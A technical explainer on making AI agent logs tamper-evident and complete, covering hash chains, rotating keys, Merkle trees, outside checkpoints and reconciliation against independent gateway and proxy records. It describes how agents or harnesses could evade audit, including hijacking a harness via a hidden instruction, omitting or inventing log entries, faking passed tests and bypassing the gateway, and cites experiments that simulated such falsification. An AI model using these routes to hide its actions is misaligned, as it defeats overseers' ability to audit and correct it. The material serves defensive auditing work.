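HMAC is a standard way to compute such a keyed code. Someone without K can't work out the new codes after removing the email. But an auditor needs K to check the log, and anyone who has K can also forge entries. Digital signatures avoid this, because the writer signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Since h_4 depends on all four events, one signature on h_4 covers them all. Sharif estimates that a signature takes 1 to 2 milliseconds and a hash about 0.01 milliseconds, so it makes sense to sign only some of the hashes in a busy log.

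Neither method stops whoever holds the key from rewriting the log. If the harness holds the key and the agent can modify the harness, the agent may be able to sign a rewritten chain. When a separate component writes the records, Sharif recommends that the component sign them with its own key.

An attacker who breaks into the machine that writes the log may also find the key there. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a way to protect the earlier entries even then. Leaving out the encryption that their method also provides, the machine computes a code z_i for each entry with a key A_i, and then derives the next key:

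z_i = HMAC(A_i, h_i)

A_(i+1) = H(A_i)

It then deletes A_i. A hash can't be reversed, so A_4 doesn't reveal A_3. A trusted second machine has the first key, so it can compute all the others and check the log.

In the example, a hidden instruction in the document might lead the agent to take over its harness just after entry 3. The agent finds A_4 and can write anything it likes from entry 4 onwards, but it can't produce a new version of entry 3, because that needs A_3. This protects the entries that an investigator probably needs most, the ones leading up to the takeover. An attacker who arrives after the machine writes an entry but before it deletes the key can still change that entry.

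An earlier conference paper by Schneier and Kelsey, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describes the limits of the method. Once attackers control the machine, they can make it log whatever they want. Cryptography can't prevent deletion either; that requires write-once hardware, such as a recordable CD or a printer. If the machine always has a fast and reliable connection to a trusted one, it can send each entry there immediately instead. Most harnesses have such a connection most of the time, so changing keys would mainly protect events that wait in a local buffer during an outage.

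The trusted machine holds every key in this scheme, so it could forge entries. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public keys so that an outside auditor can verify the log without being able to forge it.

### Merkle trees

To check one event in a long chain, an auditor has to follow the chain from that event to a hash they trust. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) says this might take 800 MB of data for a log of 80 million events, compared with 3 KB for the paper's prototype.

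It uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. With four events, the writer computes:

- a, b, c and d, the hashes of events 1 to 4
- left = H(a, b) and right = H(c, d)
- root = H(left, right)

The writer then signs the root. To prove that the log contains event 3, the email, the writer gives the auditor the event, d and left. The auditor computes c, then right, then the root, and compares the result with the signed root. This method, called an inclusion proof, takes two extra hashes for four events and about 27 for 80 million. It doesn't show the auditor the other events, which may concern other clients.

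A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier date. If the auditor noted the root when the log held two events, that root is the value of left. The writer now supplies right, and the auditor computes H(left, right). If the result matches the new root, the first two events are unchanged, because no value of right would produce a match if the writer had altered event 2.

The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. Both rates are far above the 100 events a second of the busy source described earlier. *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014) points out that Certificate Transparency uses the same kind of tree. Certificate Transparency is a set of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

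A Merkle tree reduces the computation needed to check a log, but someone still has to run the checks. Crosby and Wallach warn that a writer who knows nobody will audit an event can tamper with it without being caught.

### Checkpoints held by another party

A writer with the signing key can also keep two logs. The firm could show its client the chain 11, 55, 33, 69 and show a regulator the chain 11, 55, 95, which omits the email. Both chains are valid, so the client and the regulator can detect the problem only by comparing what they received.

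A checkpoint is a copy of the log's latest hash or root and its number of entries, kept by someone outside the writer's control. Once an auditor holds the checkpoint "four entries, 69", any shorter or rewritten log the firm presents to that auditor will contradict it. In Crosby and Wallach's design, every source immediately forwards the signed root it gets for a new event to auditors, so that the source and the log's operator can't later agree to drop the event. At least one auditor has to be honest, and the auditors need to exchange roots to catch an operator who shows them different logs.

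Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines store checkpoints for each other. One machine sends its latest hash to another, which writes it into its own log. Ten harnesses could do this without an outside party, but if a single team runs all ten, one administrator may be able to rewrite all ten logs.

In disputes between companies, where the checkpoints should be kept depends on whom both sides trust to hold them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) considers a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Two companies that have agreed on an auditor can use a public log or a timestamping authority, a service that signs a hash together with the time. The paper recommends a public blockchain only for parties that have not agreed on anyone in advance.

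The table shows what an auditor can detect with each method.

| Method | Entry changed or removed from the middle | Entries cut from the end | Whole chain rewritten | Different versions for different readers | Event never written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | only if the attacker didn't recompute the hashes | no | no | no | no |
| Keyed code or signature | yes, unless the attacker has the key | no | yes, unless the attacker has the key | no | no |
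| Changing key | yes, for entries before the break-in | only if a closing record is missing | yes, for entries before the break-in | no | no |
| Merkle tree with a signed root | yes, unless the attacker has the key | no, if the attacker presents an older signed root | yes, unless the attacker has the key | no | no |
| Any of these with outside checkpoints | yes, up to the last checkpoint | yes, up to the last checkpoint | yes, up to the last checkpoint | yes, if the readers compare checkpoints | no |

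### Loss at the end of a log

To detect that entries are missing from the end of a chain, an auditor needs another source for how many there should be. One option is a signed closing record that states the number of entries. In Sharif's draft, the closing record also contains a hash covering the whole session, and operators should keep a copy of that hash in a separate system.

An agent that crashes leaves no closing record. The draft suggests that monitoring software then add an artificial one, labelled as recovery from a crash. Someone could therefore cut off the last entries, blame a crash, and get a shortened log that still ends with a closing record. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine writes the closing record and then deletes its last key, so a later attacker can't close the log at an earlier point. If the trusted machine finds no closing record, that is a reason to suspect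 tampering, though an innocent crash has the same effect.

A closing record also comes too late for an agent that runs for days. The harness can instead sign its heartbeats and add the latest hash to the sequence number in each one. If the central store keeps them out of the agent's reach, they serve as checkpoints. The number of events that someone can cut from the end without contradicting one is then about:

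exposed events = events per second × seconds since the last checkpoint

If a system logs 100 events a second, a heartbeat every minute leaves up to 6,000 events exposed, and a heartbeat every hour leaves up to 360,000. If the heartbeats aren't signed, an attacker could send a false one with a lower number.

AWS CloudTrail can produce an hourly digest file that lists the past hour's log files with their hashes, identifies the previous digest, and carries Amazon's signature. If someone deletes a log file, the digest still lists it. If they delete the digest as well, the next one refers to a digest that no longer exists. To hide the end of the log, they would have to keep deleting each new digest, and a customer who expects one every hour would notice. CloudTrail delivers a digest even when there was no activity, so the customer can tell a quiet hour from a deleted one. The customer still has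 to trust AWS, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note, because AWS writes both the log files and the digests.

RFC 5848, the internet standard for signed syslog messages, lets a collector detect individual missing messages. The sender regularly adds a signed block that contains the hashes of recent messages, the number of the first one and how many there are. If a block covers messages 1 to 20 and the collector has no message that matches the twelfth hash, message 12 is missing, whether an attacker removed it or the network dropped it. The blocks are numbered too, so a lost block leaves a gap in the numbering. Messages sent after the last block that arrived can still go missing without detection.

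### Events that nobody wrote

Hashes can't reveal an event that was never logged. Suppose the harness in the example never records the email. Its chain is then 11, 55, 95, the same as if someone had deleted the email and recomputed the hashes. A checkpoint can expose the deletion, because an auditor may hold the earlier value 33 or 69, which doesn't match the new chain. But if the harness never recorded the email, those values never existed, and every signature, tree and checkpoint is consistent with the log. Sequence numbers don't help either, because the harness numbers only the events it writes.

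Kelsey acknowledged this in a 2006 message, writing that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written" (quoted in Travis H., 2006, *Interesting bit of a quote*).

Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal of Agent Flight Recorder: "the recorder guarantees integrity of recorded events, not that all events reach the recorder". Their prototype links an agent's events in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree over every hundred events, and places a hash based on the tree's root on a blockchain. They tested it on an artificial log of 10,000 events by tampering at ten different positions:

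| Tampering | Detected with the hash chain | With Merkle trees added | With the blockchain added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Create a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions of the final event because each entry holds only the hash of the one before it. The Merkle trees caught these, but the 10,000 events filled exactly 100 trees, so none were left in an unfinished tree. In a log of 10,050 events, the last 50 probably would have been. The paper also states that detecting whether events were cut from the end of a log after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

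The full system adds only about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. It took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain text logging. The paper describes the larger figures as additions, but its table shows that they are totals. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder prepares a blockchain transaction after every hundredth event.

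The paper estimates that a checkpoint every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event a second, up to 100 seconds of events would not yet be covered by a checkpoint. A checkpoint every ten events would cut that to ten seconds and cost about $23 on the cheap network. These prices are based on measured usage and assumed fees.

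They also measured the overhead on 38 events from five real runs of SWE-agent, the harness whose records often lacked tool calls in the tests by Dai and colleagues. If any calls were missing from the records of these five runs, the recorder would have sealed those records without raising an error.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the tool gateway in a protected part of the processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. An auditor could then check that the operator hadn't switched off recording in the gateway. A script could still contact the mail server directly, without the gateway recording it, unless the network blocks that route.

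### A test with 500 detections

A perfect result in a tampering test can look like evidence of completeness. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested a log of signed human decisions about whether a halted agent may continue. The log links its entries with keyed codes. Fernandez tampered with ten-entry logs in five ways, 100 times each:

- changing a field in a middle entry
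- deleting the middle entry
- swapping the first two entries
- replacing an entry's code with random characters
- forging the first entry's code and adjusting the second entry to match

The check detected all 500 tampering attempts, which is good evidence that the software implements the keyed chain correctly. But the simulated attacker never had the key, so a correct program should detect these changes every time, and repeating each one 100 times adds little. None of the five strategies removed entries from the end of the log, and a chain can't reveal that kind of removal by itself.

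Fernandez also started every trial with a full log and then damaged it. To test for unwritten events, Fernandez would have needed to perform ten actions, let the log record only nine of them, and run the same check. The nine entries would form a valid chain, so the check would pass every time. The 100% detection rate therefore does not measure how many events were missing from the log before the tampering began.

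### Why the methods are still useful

A log can pass every check and still lack the one email that matters. One could object that this makes these methods useless, or even harmful, because readers could take "verified" to mean "complete". The second worry is reasonable, so an operator should state whether it has checked that the log is unaltered or that it is complete.

But people often have no reason to remove an event until later. In March, nobody at the firm knows that the email to the press address will lead to a lawsuit in June. By then, anyone who wants to hide the email must delete it from a log whose checkpoint an auditor has held since March, so the auditor can detect the deletion. The methods help less against an agent or employee who plans from the start to hide an action, and so knows which event to leave out.

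Checkpoints also commit the writer to what it claimed at the time. Without a checkpoint, the firm in Zhao's case could add the missing fourth email to the agent's log after hearing about the gateway's log, and pretend it had been there all along. A checkpoint would force the firm to explain why its log lacked the email. An honest firm accused of inventing an approval afterwards can show that a checkpoint from the same day already covered the approval.

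A signed log can help with completeness if another system refuses to act without proof that an entry was logged. In Certificate Transparency, a log gives the applicant a signed promise to include a new certificate, and major browsers reject certificates that come without such promises. Websites therefore have a strong reason to get their certificates logged. Similarly, the firm's mail gateway could refuse any email from the agent that lacks a signed receipt showing that the intention to send it was recorded. The agent could then send an unrecorded email only by bypassing the gateway.

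## What does a second, independent record add?

A second record can reveal actions the harness never logged, which signing the harness's own log cannot do. The second record has to be independent, meaning that neither the agent nor its harness controls the component that writes it. At the firm, the mail gateway's log is an independent record of the emails the agent sends. An auditor reconciles this log with the harness's log by listing the emails missing from each.

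The method comes from financial auditing. Its two directions correspond to occurrence and completeness, which ACCA, a professional body for accountants, lists as separate categories under ISA 315.

### Reconciling two logs

Equal totals don't show that two logs agree. In an invented week, the agent's log and the gateway's log each list 40 emails with attachments, but only 38 of them appear in both. Each log lacks two emails that the other has, and an operator who compared only the totals would notice nothing. A reconciliation would find all four:

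1. The auditor sets the scope and period, then waits until late events for that period should have arrived.
2. They pair entries that share a correlation identifier. For entries without one, they compare the recipient, the attachment's hash and the time.
3. They check that the paired entries agree on these details.
4. They look for an explanation for every entry left over in either log.

Each entry can belong to only one pair. Otherwise, if the agent sent the same file to the same person twice but the harness logged it once, both deliveries would match the single log entry and the comparison would miss the missing one.

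| Result | Possible explanations | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the gateway has the email | The agent bypassed its harness, the harness lost the event, or a person used the agent's account | The identity of the program that connected to the gateway |
| Only the agent's log has the email | The email never left, the gateway lost the event, or the harness logged something that didn't happen | The mail server's reply, or the recipient's copy |
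| Both have it, with different recipients or hashes | One of the two logs is wrong, or something changed the email on its way | The recipient's copy |

The agent's log contains 38 of the 40 deliveries the gateway recorded that week, so it is 95% complete relative to the gateway. This figure leaves out any emails that both logs missed, and an auditor can only estimate how many there were.

### Why the agent's own log can't be enough

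Zhao proves that, under certain assumptions, an auditor who reads only the agent's own log can never confirm a claim about everything the agent did. Zhao's example is the claim that a person approved beforehand every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. The auditor can reach one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable.

The proof assumes the following:

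- The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It writes and may sign its own log, and it may leave out actions, but it never records an action that it didn't take.
- Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records.
- The auditor follows a sound rule. It gives "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

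The central step is to compare two possible histories of March that leave the same records. In the first, the agent sent three emails, all with permission, and logged all three. In the second, it also sent a fourth email without permission and left it out of the log. The claim is true in the first history and false in the second. An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees the same three entries either way, so they must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

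An unlogged email could always exist, however many approved emails the log contains. In a corollary on coverage, Zhao states the general result that no sound rule can ever return "supported" if a violating action could always be added to the history without changing the independent records that the auditor reads.

Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints of the agent's log don't help distinguish the two histories, because they are identical in both. Zhao states this as a separate corollary on integrity and completeness.

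The same reasoning applies to approvals. If the agent's log is the only record that a person approved an email, the approval may never have happened. An independent record of the approval that omits the recipient leaves the same doubt, because the person may have approved sending the file to someone else.

### One exception can refute a claim

Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting one. The gateway logged the delivery of the email to the press address, and the agent's own log shows that the agent sent it. The authorization server's log is complete for the period and contains no permission for that email. If these records are accurate, the claim about March is false, however many other emails are missing from the agent's log. So an auditor can refute a claim with an incomplete agent log, but to support one they need records in which any violation would have appeared.

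Even the refutation depends on one complete log, because the auditor has to show that a permission is absent. Another email in the case, tx-31, also has no surviving permission, but the server's log for that hour was lost in the storage migration, so Zhao treats the email as undecidable.

The auditor can't determine whether the fourth email at the gateway is covered by the claim either. The server has no matching permission, but a person may have sent the email from the agent's account, so it may fall outside a claim about what the agent sent. If the gateway also recorded which program connected, the auditor could probably tell who sent it. The second record still helped, because with only the three entries in the signed log, the auditor had no reason to ask about a fourth email.

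### Testing the assumptions

Contrary to the first assumption, a harness can also invent entries. Even more histories then fit the same records, so the auditor still can't conclude "supported". The refutation also becomes weaker. The auditor relied on the agent's own entry to establish that the agent had sent the email to the press address, and would now need the gateway to identify the sender.

The assumption about independent writers is harder to satisfy. In Zhao's case, the firm's IT team exports the gateway's log and its identity team exports the server's. Both teams work for the firm whose claim is under audit, and one administrator may have access to everything. Gateways also lose events in all the ways other sources do. An incomplete gateway log can still expose missing emails, but it can't support a claim about every email.

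The proof also requires certainty, because a sound rule must never be wrong. Financial auditors work with samples and accept some risk of error, but Zhao doesn't consider either practice. If a harness has correctly recorded hundreds of test emails in its signed log, that is some evidence that it records other emails too. Under Zhao's result, such a log can't prove a claim, but it can still make the claim more likely.

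The corollary on coverage applies only if a violating action could occur without changing the independent records. An operator can try to rule this out by ensuring that emails can leave the firm only through the gateway and that the gateway logs every one. Any extra email would then change the gateway's log. Zhao gives such a gateway as an example of what an auditor would need beyond the conditions in the proof.

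All the records in the case are invented, and Zhao hasn't tested the method. The proposed test is to plant known violations in complete sets of records, delete some of the records, re-sign the shortened log and count how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### An older idea from computer networks

Computer scientists used second records for this purpose well before AI agents. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) presents a system for networks whose computers belong to organisations that may not trust each other. Every computer keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives. As *CFT-Forensics* (2023) describes it, the sender signs each message and attaches a hash from its log, and the receiver replies with its own signature and hash. Both store a copy of the message, so it appears in two logs with different owners.

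Other computers, called witnesses, check the logs. According to *TNIC* (2025), which builds a version of the system on special network hardware, a receiver in the original design forwards each message to the sender's witnesses. They check that the message also appears in the sender's log. The witnesses also replay the log through a reference copy of the software and compare the results. This works only if the software always produces the same outputs from the same inputs. An AI model often doesn't, so an auditor would have to use the model's logged replies as inputs and replay only the harness.

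Haeberlen and colleagues' system detects a fault only if it affects a message that reaches a correctly working computer. In their example, computer C breaks the rules by requesting storage from computer B without first returning what it already has. Computer A sees only B's replies, which look correct, so it can't expose C unless B shares what it knows. Similarly, a gateway run by someone who wants to protect the agent's team would be of little use to an auditor.

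Their system also distinguishes a "suspected" computer from an "exposed" one. A computer that hasn't acknowledged a message is only suspected, because the message may be late, and the suspicion ends when the computer acknowledges it. An operator could likewise treat an unmatched email as only suspected until the time allowed for late events has passed.

To detect every fault, the computers must send extra messages, and the number of these grows with the square of the number of computers. This limited the system to a few hundred computers. If the operators accept a high probability of detection instead of certainty, the number of extra messages grows much more slowly.

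Three years later, Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, in *Accountable Virtual Machines*, moved the recording outside the audited software, so existing programs could run unmodified. *VMM-Based Log-Tampering and Loss Detection Scheme* similarly collects a copy of an operating system's log from outside that system and compares it with the original to find tampering. Proposals for agents have been slower to add a second writer. *AUDITA* (2026), a design for auditing multi-agent systems, traces its records back to PeerReview and notes that an IETF draft for hash-chained agent records provides for only one writer.

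### How real harnesses keep their records

In a preprint, Dai and colleagues tested the idea on agent software. They first checked whether any of sixteen open-source frameworks, mostly for coding agents, keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework, and found that none does. Three keep a log to which the framework only adds entries, and one of these also computes a checksum over the log. The other thirteen keep no such log.

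An AI model read the source code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave the other partial credit where the first model gave none. People rechecked some of the study's other verdicts, but not this one. The sample leaves out closed products such as Claude Code, whose source code the researchers couldn't examine.

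They then added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent, and made aider write false records while it ran. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a statement the model never wrote, that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. This result follows from how hash chains work, so the test illustrates Zhao's corollary rather than measuring how often it applies.

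The gaps in SWE-agent's records are more informative, because nobody introduced them on purpose. In 28 runs, GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%) were missing from the saved records of 19 runs. SWE-agent rejects any reply that contains more than one call, which accounts for 21 of the missing calls. Another 14 had an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and two remain unexplained. SWE-agent reported each rejection to the model but saved neither the reply nor the rejection.

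SWE-agent didn't execute the calls it refused, so its records are mostly missing attempts rather than effects. An investigator may still need to know about those attempts. If an agent tried to delete a database and list a folder in the same reply, the record would show neither attempt.

The size of the gap also depended on the model. Dai and colleagues count 4 misleading records out of 28 when SWE-agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4, and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. Changing only the model may therefore make a log less complete, so operators should repeat any completeness tests after the change. Across all 365 unaltered records in the comparison, 33 were misleading, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

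### Can a careful reader notice a gap?

Reading the log more carefully is a poor substitute for a second record. Dai and colleagues took 115 records and made a copy of each with one item removed, changed or added. Three AI models and a panel of volunteers then judged whether each record had been altered, without seeing the two versions together.

| Reader | Altered records noticed | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
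|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations mainly because it flagged so many records. Even Claude's 5% false-alarm rate would be a problem in practice. If 100 out of 10,000 records were altered this way, Claude would flag about 49 of them along with roughly 515 unaltered ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven would be correct.

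Removed items were especially hard to notice. DeepSeek flagged 22% of the records with a missing item, hardly more than the 20% of unaltered records it flagged. Claude noticed 39% of the omissions, and the people noticed 35%. Asking the models more directly didn't help much with the falsified aider runs. Claude judged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek judged 8 of the 14 to be unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest records.

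These rates apply to careful alterations. The researchers revised their script five times, until another copy of Claude Sonnet 5 that saw both versions side by side could pick the altered one only 57.5% of the time, close to chance. Readers would probably notice clumsier changes more often. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, and professional auditors might do better.

The records still helped the AI models identify the software fault that the agent had worked on. The models named it correctly in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record, and in at most 17% when they had only the final code. But they overestimated how well the record supported their answers. The share of their quotations that they labelled as resting on something other than the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. An operator who asks an AI model whether a log looks complete may therefore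 get a confident answer that rests largely on the agent's account.

### Where the outside record comes from

Any harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings, so Dai and colleagues record at both of these points:

- **The model side:** all calls to the model go through a proxy, a program that passes on the requests and replies and logs them.
- **The environment side:** a monitor on the machine logs every program that starts, every file that changes and, in later tests, each program's exit code. This is a number that a program returns when it ends, usually zero if it succeeded.

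Separate software writes both logs to a database outside the harness. In the runs with GPT-5.5, the proxy was also the only network route out of the harness's isolated environment, and no connection by any other route succeeded.

To compare the model-side log with the harness's record, a short program splits both into units. A unit is one piece of text from the agent, the arguments of one tool call, or the output of one tool. Two checks then look for matching text:

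1. The check for omissions looks for each unit from the outside log in the harness's record. A unit that isn't there is an omission.
2. The reverse check looks for each unit from the harness's record in the outside log. A unit that isn't there is an invention or a changed version of something real.

For example, if the harness changes "3 tests failed" to "3 tests passed", the changed text has no match in the outside record, and the reverse check reports it. Each unit has to match within a single outside entry, so a harness can't assemble a false sentence from pieces of several real ones.

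The five harnesses use different record formats, and each format needs its own splitting rule of 15 to 26 lines of code. Some also need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself, such as a note that the run has ended. These exemptions depend on the text's position in the record, not its wording, because a harness could otherwise get a false entry exempted by adding the exempt words to it.

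The software skips text of fewer than 20 characters, so it doesn't compare a call whose only content is `cat TICKET.md`. An operator who adopts the method should probably exempt commands from this minimum, since a destructive command like `rm -rf data` is also short enough to be skipped.

### How well the comparison works

The two checks found the false content in all 28 falsified aider runs. Dai and colleagues then tested the checks on records that each had one scripted alteration, reading one record at a time as an auditor would.

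| Records | Omissions found | Changes found | Inventions found | Total | Unaltered records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 with all exemptions, 37 with only those named beforehand |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses, rules fixed first | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, two more harnesses, same rules | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

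The false-alarm figure in the first row isn't a fair test, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after seeing these records. They set every rule and exemption for the second row before the first run, so that result deserves more weight. It had no false alarms in 84 records, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range).

The zeros also apply only to the reverse check. The check for omissions flagged 15 of the same 84 records, all from SWE-agent, and in all 15 the harness had left out real tool calls. In the third row, it flagged six unaltered records in which the harness had kept only a shortened version of a long file. The count of 21 omissions in that row also depends on a correction to how the software read one harness's database. The script as originally planned would have found 16.

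A check that never flags anything would also produce no false alarms, so the researchers compared 199 unaltered records from the first two rows with the outside log of a different task. The reverse check flagged all 199.

They also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the outside log, and asked it to add one false entry to each of 100 records without being detected. The check caught all 65 false entries that used new text, but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record, because it tested only whether the text had occurred, not how many times. A stricter version, in which an outside entry can generally match only once, caught all 50 attempts in the second round, including 19 repetitions. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness, which sometimes stores the same output twice.

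### Why both sides are needed

A model-side log alone can't expose a harness that gives the model the same false information it writes in the record. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues modified a harness to report a failed test as passed, both to the model and in the record. The model-side log therefore matched the record. The environment-side log, however, included the test program's exit code, which showed the failure. Checking exit codes detected the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no alarm in 14 runs where the harness reported results correctly.

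An environment-side record alone would miss the tool calls that SWE-agent refuses, because no program starts. Only the model-side log shows those attempts. The environment-side record also can't show whether the harness correctly logged the agent's explanations of its work.

### Trusting the operator

The outside log protects against a harness that misreports, but the operator usually runs the machine that stores the log. Dai and colleagues prevented the harness from changing the database, but the database's owner could still remove that protection and rewrite the log.

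The company that provides the model can supply another independent record. For the 84 runs in the second row of the table, the researchers retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched the outside log byte for byte. Both checks gave the same results with the provider's copies as with the outside log.

An auditor can't count on getting these copies. For the two harnesses in the third row, which receive the model's replies in small pieces as it generates them, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. All 426 matched, but there was no outside record to check the other 158 against. The researchers retrieved the 708 copies within 24 hours, whereas an auditor may arrive months later. A provider's copies also cover only the traffic with the model, so an operator who wanted to hide a program's failure could still alter the environment-side log.

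### What the second record still misses

The agents in these tests used five harnesses and worked on fourteen programming tasks for at most seven minutes each. Records from agents that run for days, send emails or make payments could be harder to match. For example, long records may contain more repeated text, and the ordinary check accepted every repetition in the test with a hostile model.

Prompts are a more serious gap for an audit log. The reverse check doesn't cover the instructions that the harness records as coming from the user, because the harness passes them to the model and nothing outside the harness confirms them. A harness could add "the user asked for this file to go to the press", and the comparison wouldn't detect it. To detect it, the operator would need a separate record from the chat interface or the authorization server.

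The last tool output of a run is only partly covered, because the harness never sends it back to the model. One of the two alterations missed in the second row changed the final output of a test from "FAILED" to "PASSED". The exit code can expose this kind of change, but not a change to the rest of the output, such as a different list of files.

The environment-side record also covers only what happens on the machine. If the agent calls a booking company's service, the monitor may show that a program made the connection and exited normally, but not what the company booked. Only the company's records can show that, and the operator may have no right to see them.

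An agent can also take a route that neither record covers. The tests prevented this by leaving only one way out, but a coding agent on an employee's laptop may be able to reach the internet directly. According to Zhao, even after a successful reconciliation, no auditor can rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path. The operator can block direct connections and compare the gateway's log with the firewall's list of connections to look for remaining routes. Recording at the two points takes comparatively few resources. The proxy added about a millisecond per model call, and the outside log took up 2.78 times as much space as the harness's own records, or 1.08 times if it stored each piece of content only once.

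## How many events are missing?

An operator usually can't count missing events directly, but it can often establish a minimum number and estimate how many more there might be. The methods for doing this rest on different assumptions and can produce very different results for the same day.

This example covers every request that an invented fleet of thirty agents sends to outside services on Tuesday 10 March 2026. Most are emails, and the rest are file uploads to websites. One harness runs all thirty agents and writes one event per request. The requests should leave the firm through a gateway, which keeps its own log. An auditor reads both logs at 09:00 on 12 March, by which time late events should have arrived. For simplicity, every event in either log stands for a real request.

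### Gaps in the sequence numbers

The central store holds 9,400 events from the harness, with numbers from 1 to 9,412. If the harness started at 1 and gave each event the next number, 12 events are missing:

missing = highest number − different numbers received = 9,412 − 9,400 = 12

The auditor also knows which 12 events are missing and can request them from the harness if it still has copies. Nasdaq's *MoldUDP64 Protocol Specification* describes the stock exchange's protocol for distributing streams of messages, which similarly lets receivers request missing messages by number.

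The calculation doesn't cover events after number 9,412. The harness could have written another 88 before midnight and lost them all. A heartbeat that includes the latest event number lets an auditor detect such losses up to the time of the heartbeat. If the last heartbeat, at 23:59, gives 9,412, then only the final minute is uncertain. Nasdaq's heartbeats give the next number instead of the latest, so an auditor who confuses the two would be off by one.

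Events can also be missing at the start. *RTP* (Schulzrinne, 2003) gives a similar formula for a protocol that carries live audio and video, but the formula counts from the first number received. If events 1 to 5 never arrived, the count would start at 6 and leave them out. An auditor should count from the source's known starting number.

Duplicates also make the calculated loss too low. Schulzrinne counts them as received, so 12 duplicates would hide the 12 missing events, and 20 would give a loss of −8. That may be acceptable for monitoring a phone call, but an auditor should count distinct sequence numbers rather than entries. The calculated loss can also be too high if the harness sometimes takes a number and then abandons the entry, which leaves a gap where no event is missing.

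Most importantly, the method finds only events that received a number. The systemd journal, a widely used Linux logging system, assigns the number when it writes an entry to disk, according to the manual page *sd_journal_get_seqnum(3)*. An event lost before then leaves no gap in the numbering. A harness should therefore assign the number as early as it can, ideally when it records the intention to act.

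### Restarts and duplicate counters

Suppose the harness restarts at noon and numbers its events from 1 again. If the morning's event 300 is lost, an auditor can miss the loss because the afternoon also has an event 300. To avoid this, the auditor must count the two series separately, which requires the same kind of series identifier that a receiver needs to discard duplicates.

systemd uses a random identifier. Kelsey (2010), in *Signed Syslog Messages*, uses one that increases at every restart. The difference matters if an entire series is lost. If the identifier goes up by exactly one each time and the store holds series 41 and 43, the auditor can see that series 42 is absent. Random identifiers wouldn't show this. Kelsey also allows the start time as an identifier, which puts the series in order but doesn't reveal that one is absent. Even with consecutive identifiers, the auditor can't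 tell how many events series 42 contained, unless a heartbeat from it survives.

The audio and video protocol has a rule for restarts that audit logs shouldn't use. If the sequence number jumps by 3,000 or more and the next packet continues from there, the receiver treats the jump as a long dropout or a restart and resets its loss count. In an audit log, this would remove the largest losses from the total. The protocol's sequence numbers also start again after 65,536 packets. At 100 events a second, an audit log would reach that limit in about 11 minutes. A 64-bit counter, such as the one Nasdaq uses, effectively never runs out.

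Some gaps are harmless because the reader has only part of a series. systemd often spreads one series over several files, so an auditor has to combine them before looking for gaps. Kelsey describes collectors meant to receive only some of a source's messages. Such a collector can't detect losses, because a missing number may belong to a message meant for another collector. A source with several destinations should therefore keep a separate counter for each, which the standard allows.

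### What neither log contains

The gateway's log for 10 March has 9,700 events. After matching the two logs, the auditor finds 9,215 requests in both:

| | In the gateway's log | Not in the gateway's log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the harness's log | 9,215 | 185 | 9,400 |
| Not in the harness's log | 485 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 9,700 | unknown | unknown |

Together, the harness's and gateway's logs contain 9,885 different requests. The harness's log is missing at least 485 events, and the gateway's log is missing at least 185. Gaps in the sequence numbers can account for only 12 of the 485, so at least 473 never received a number.

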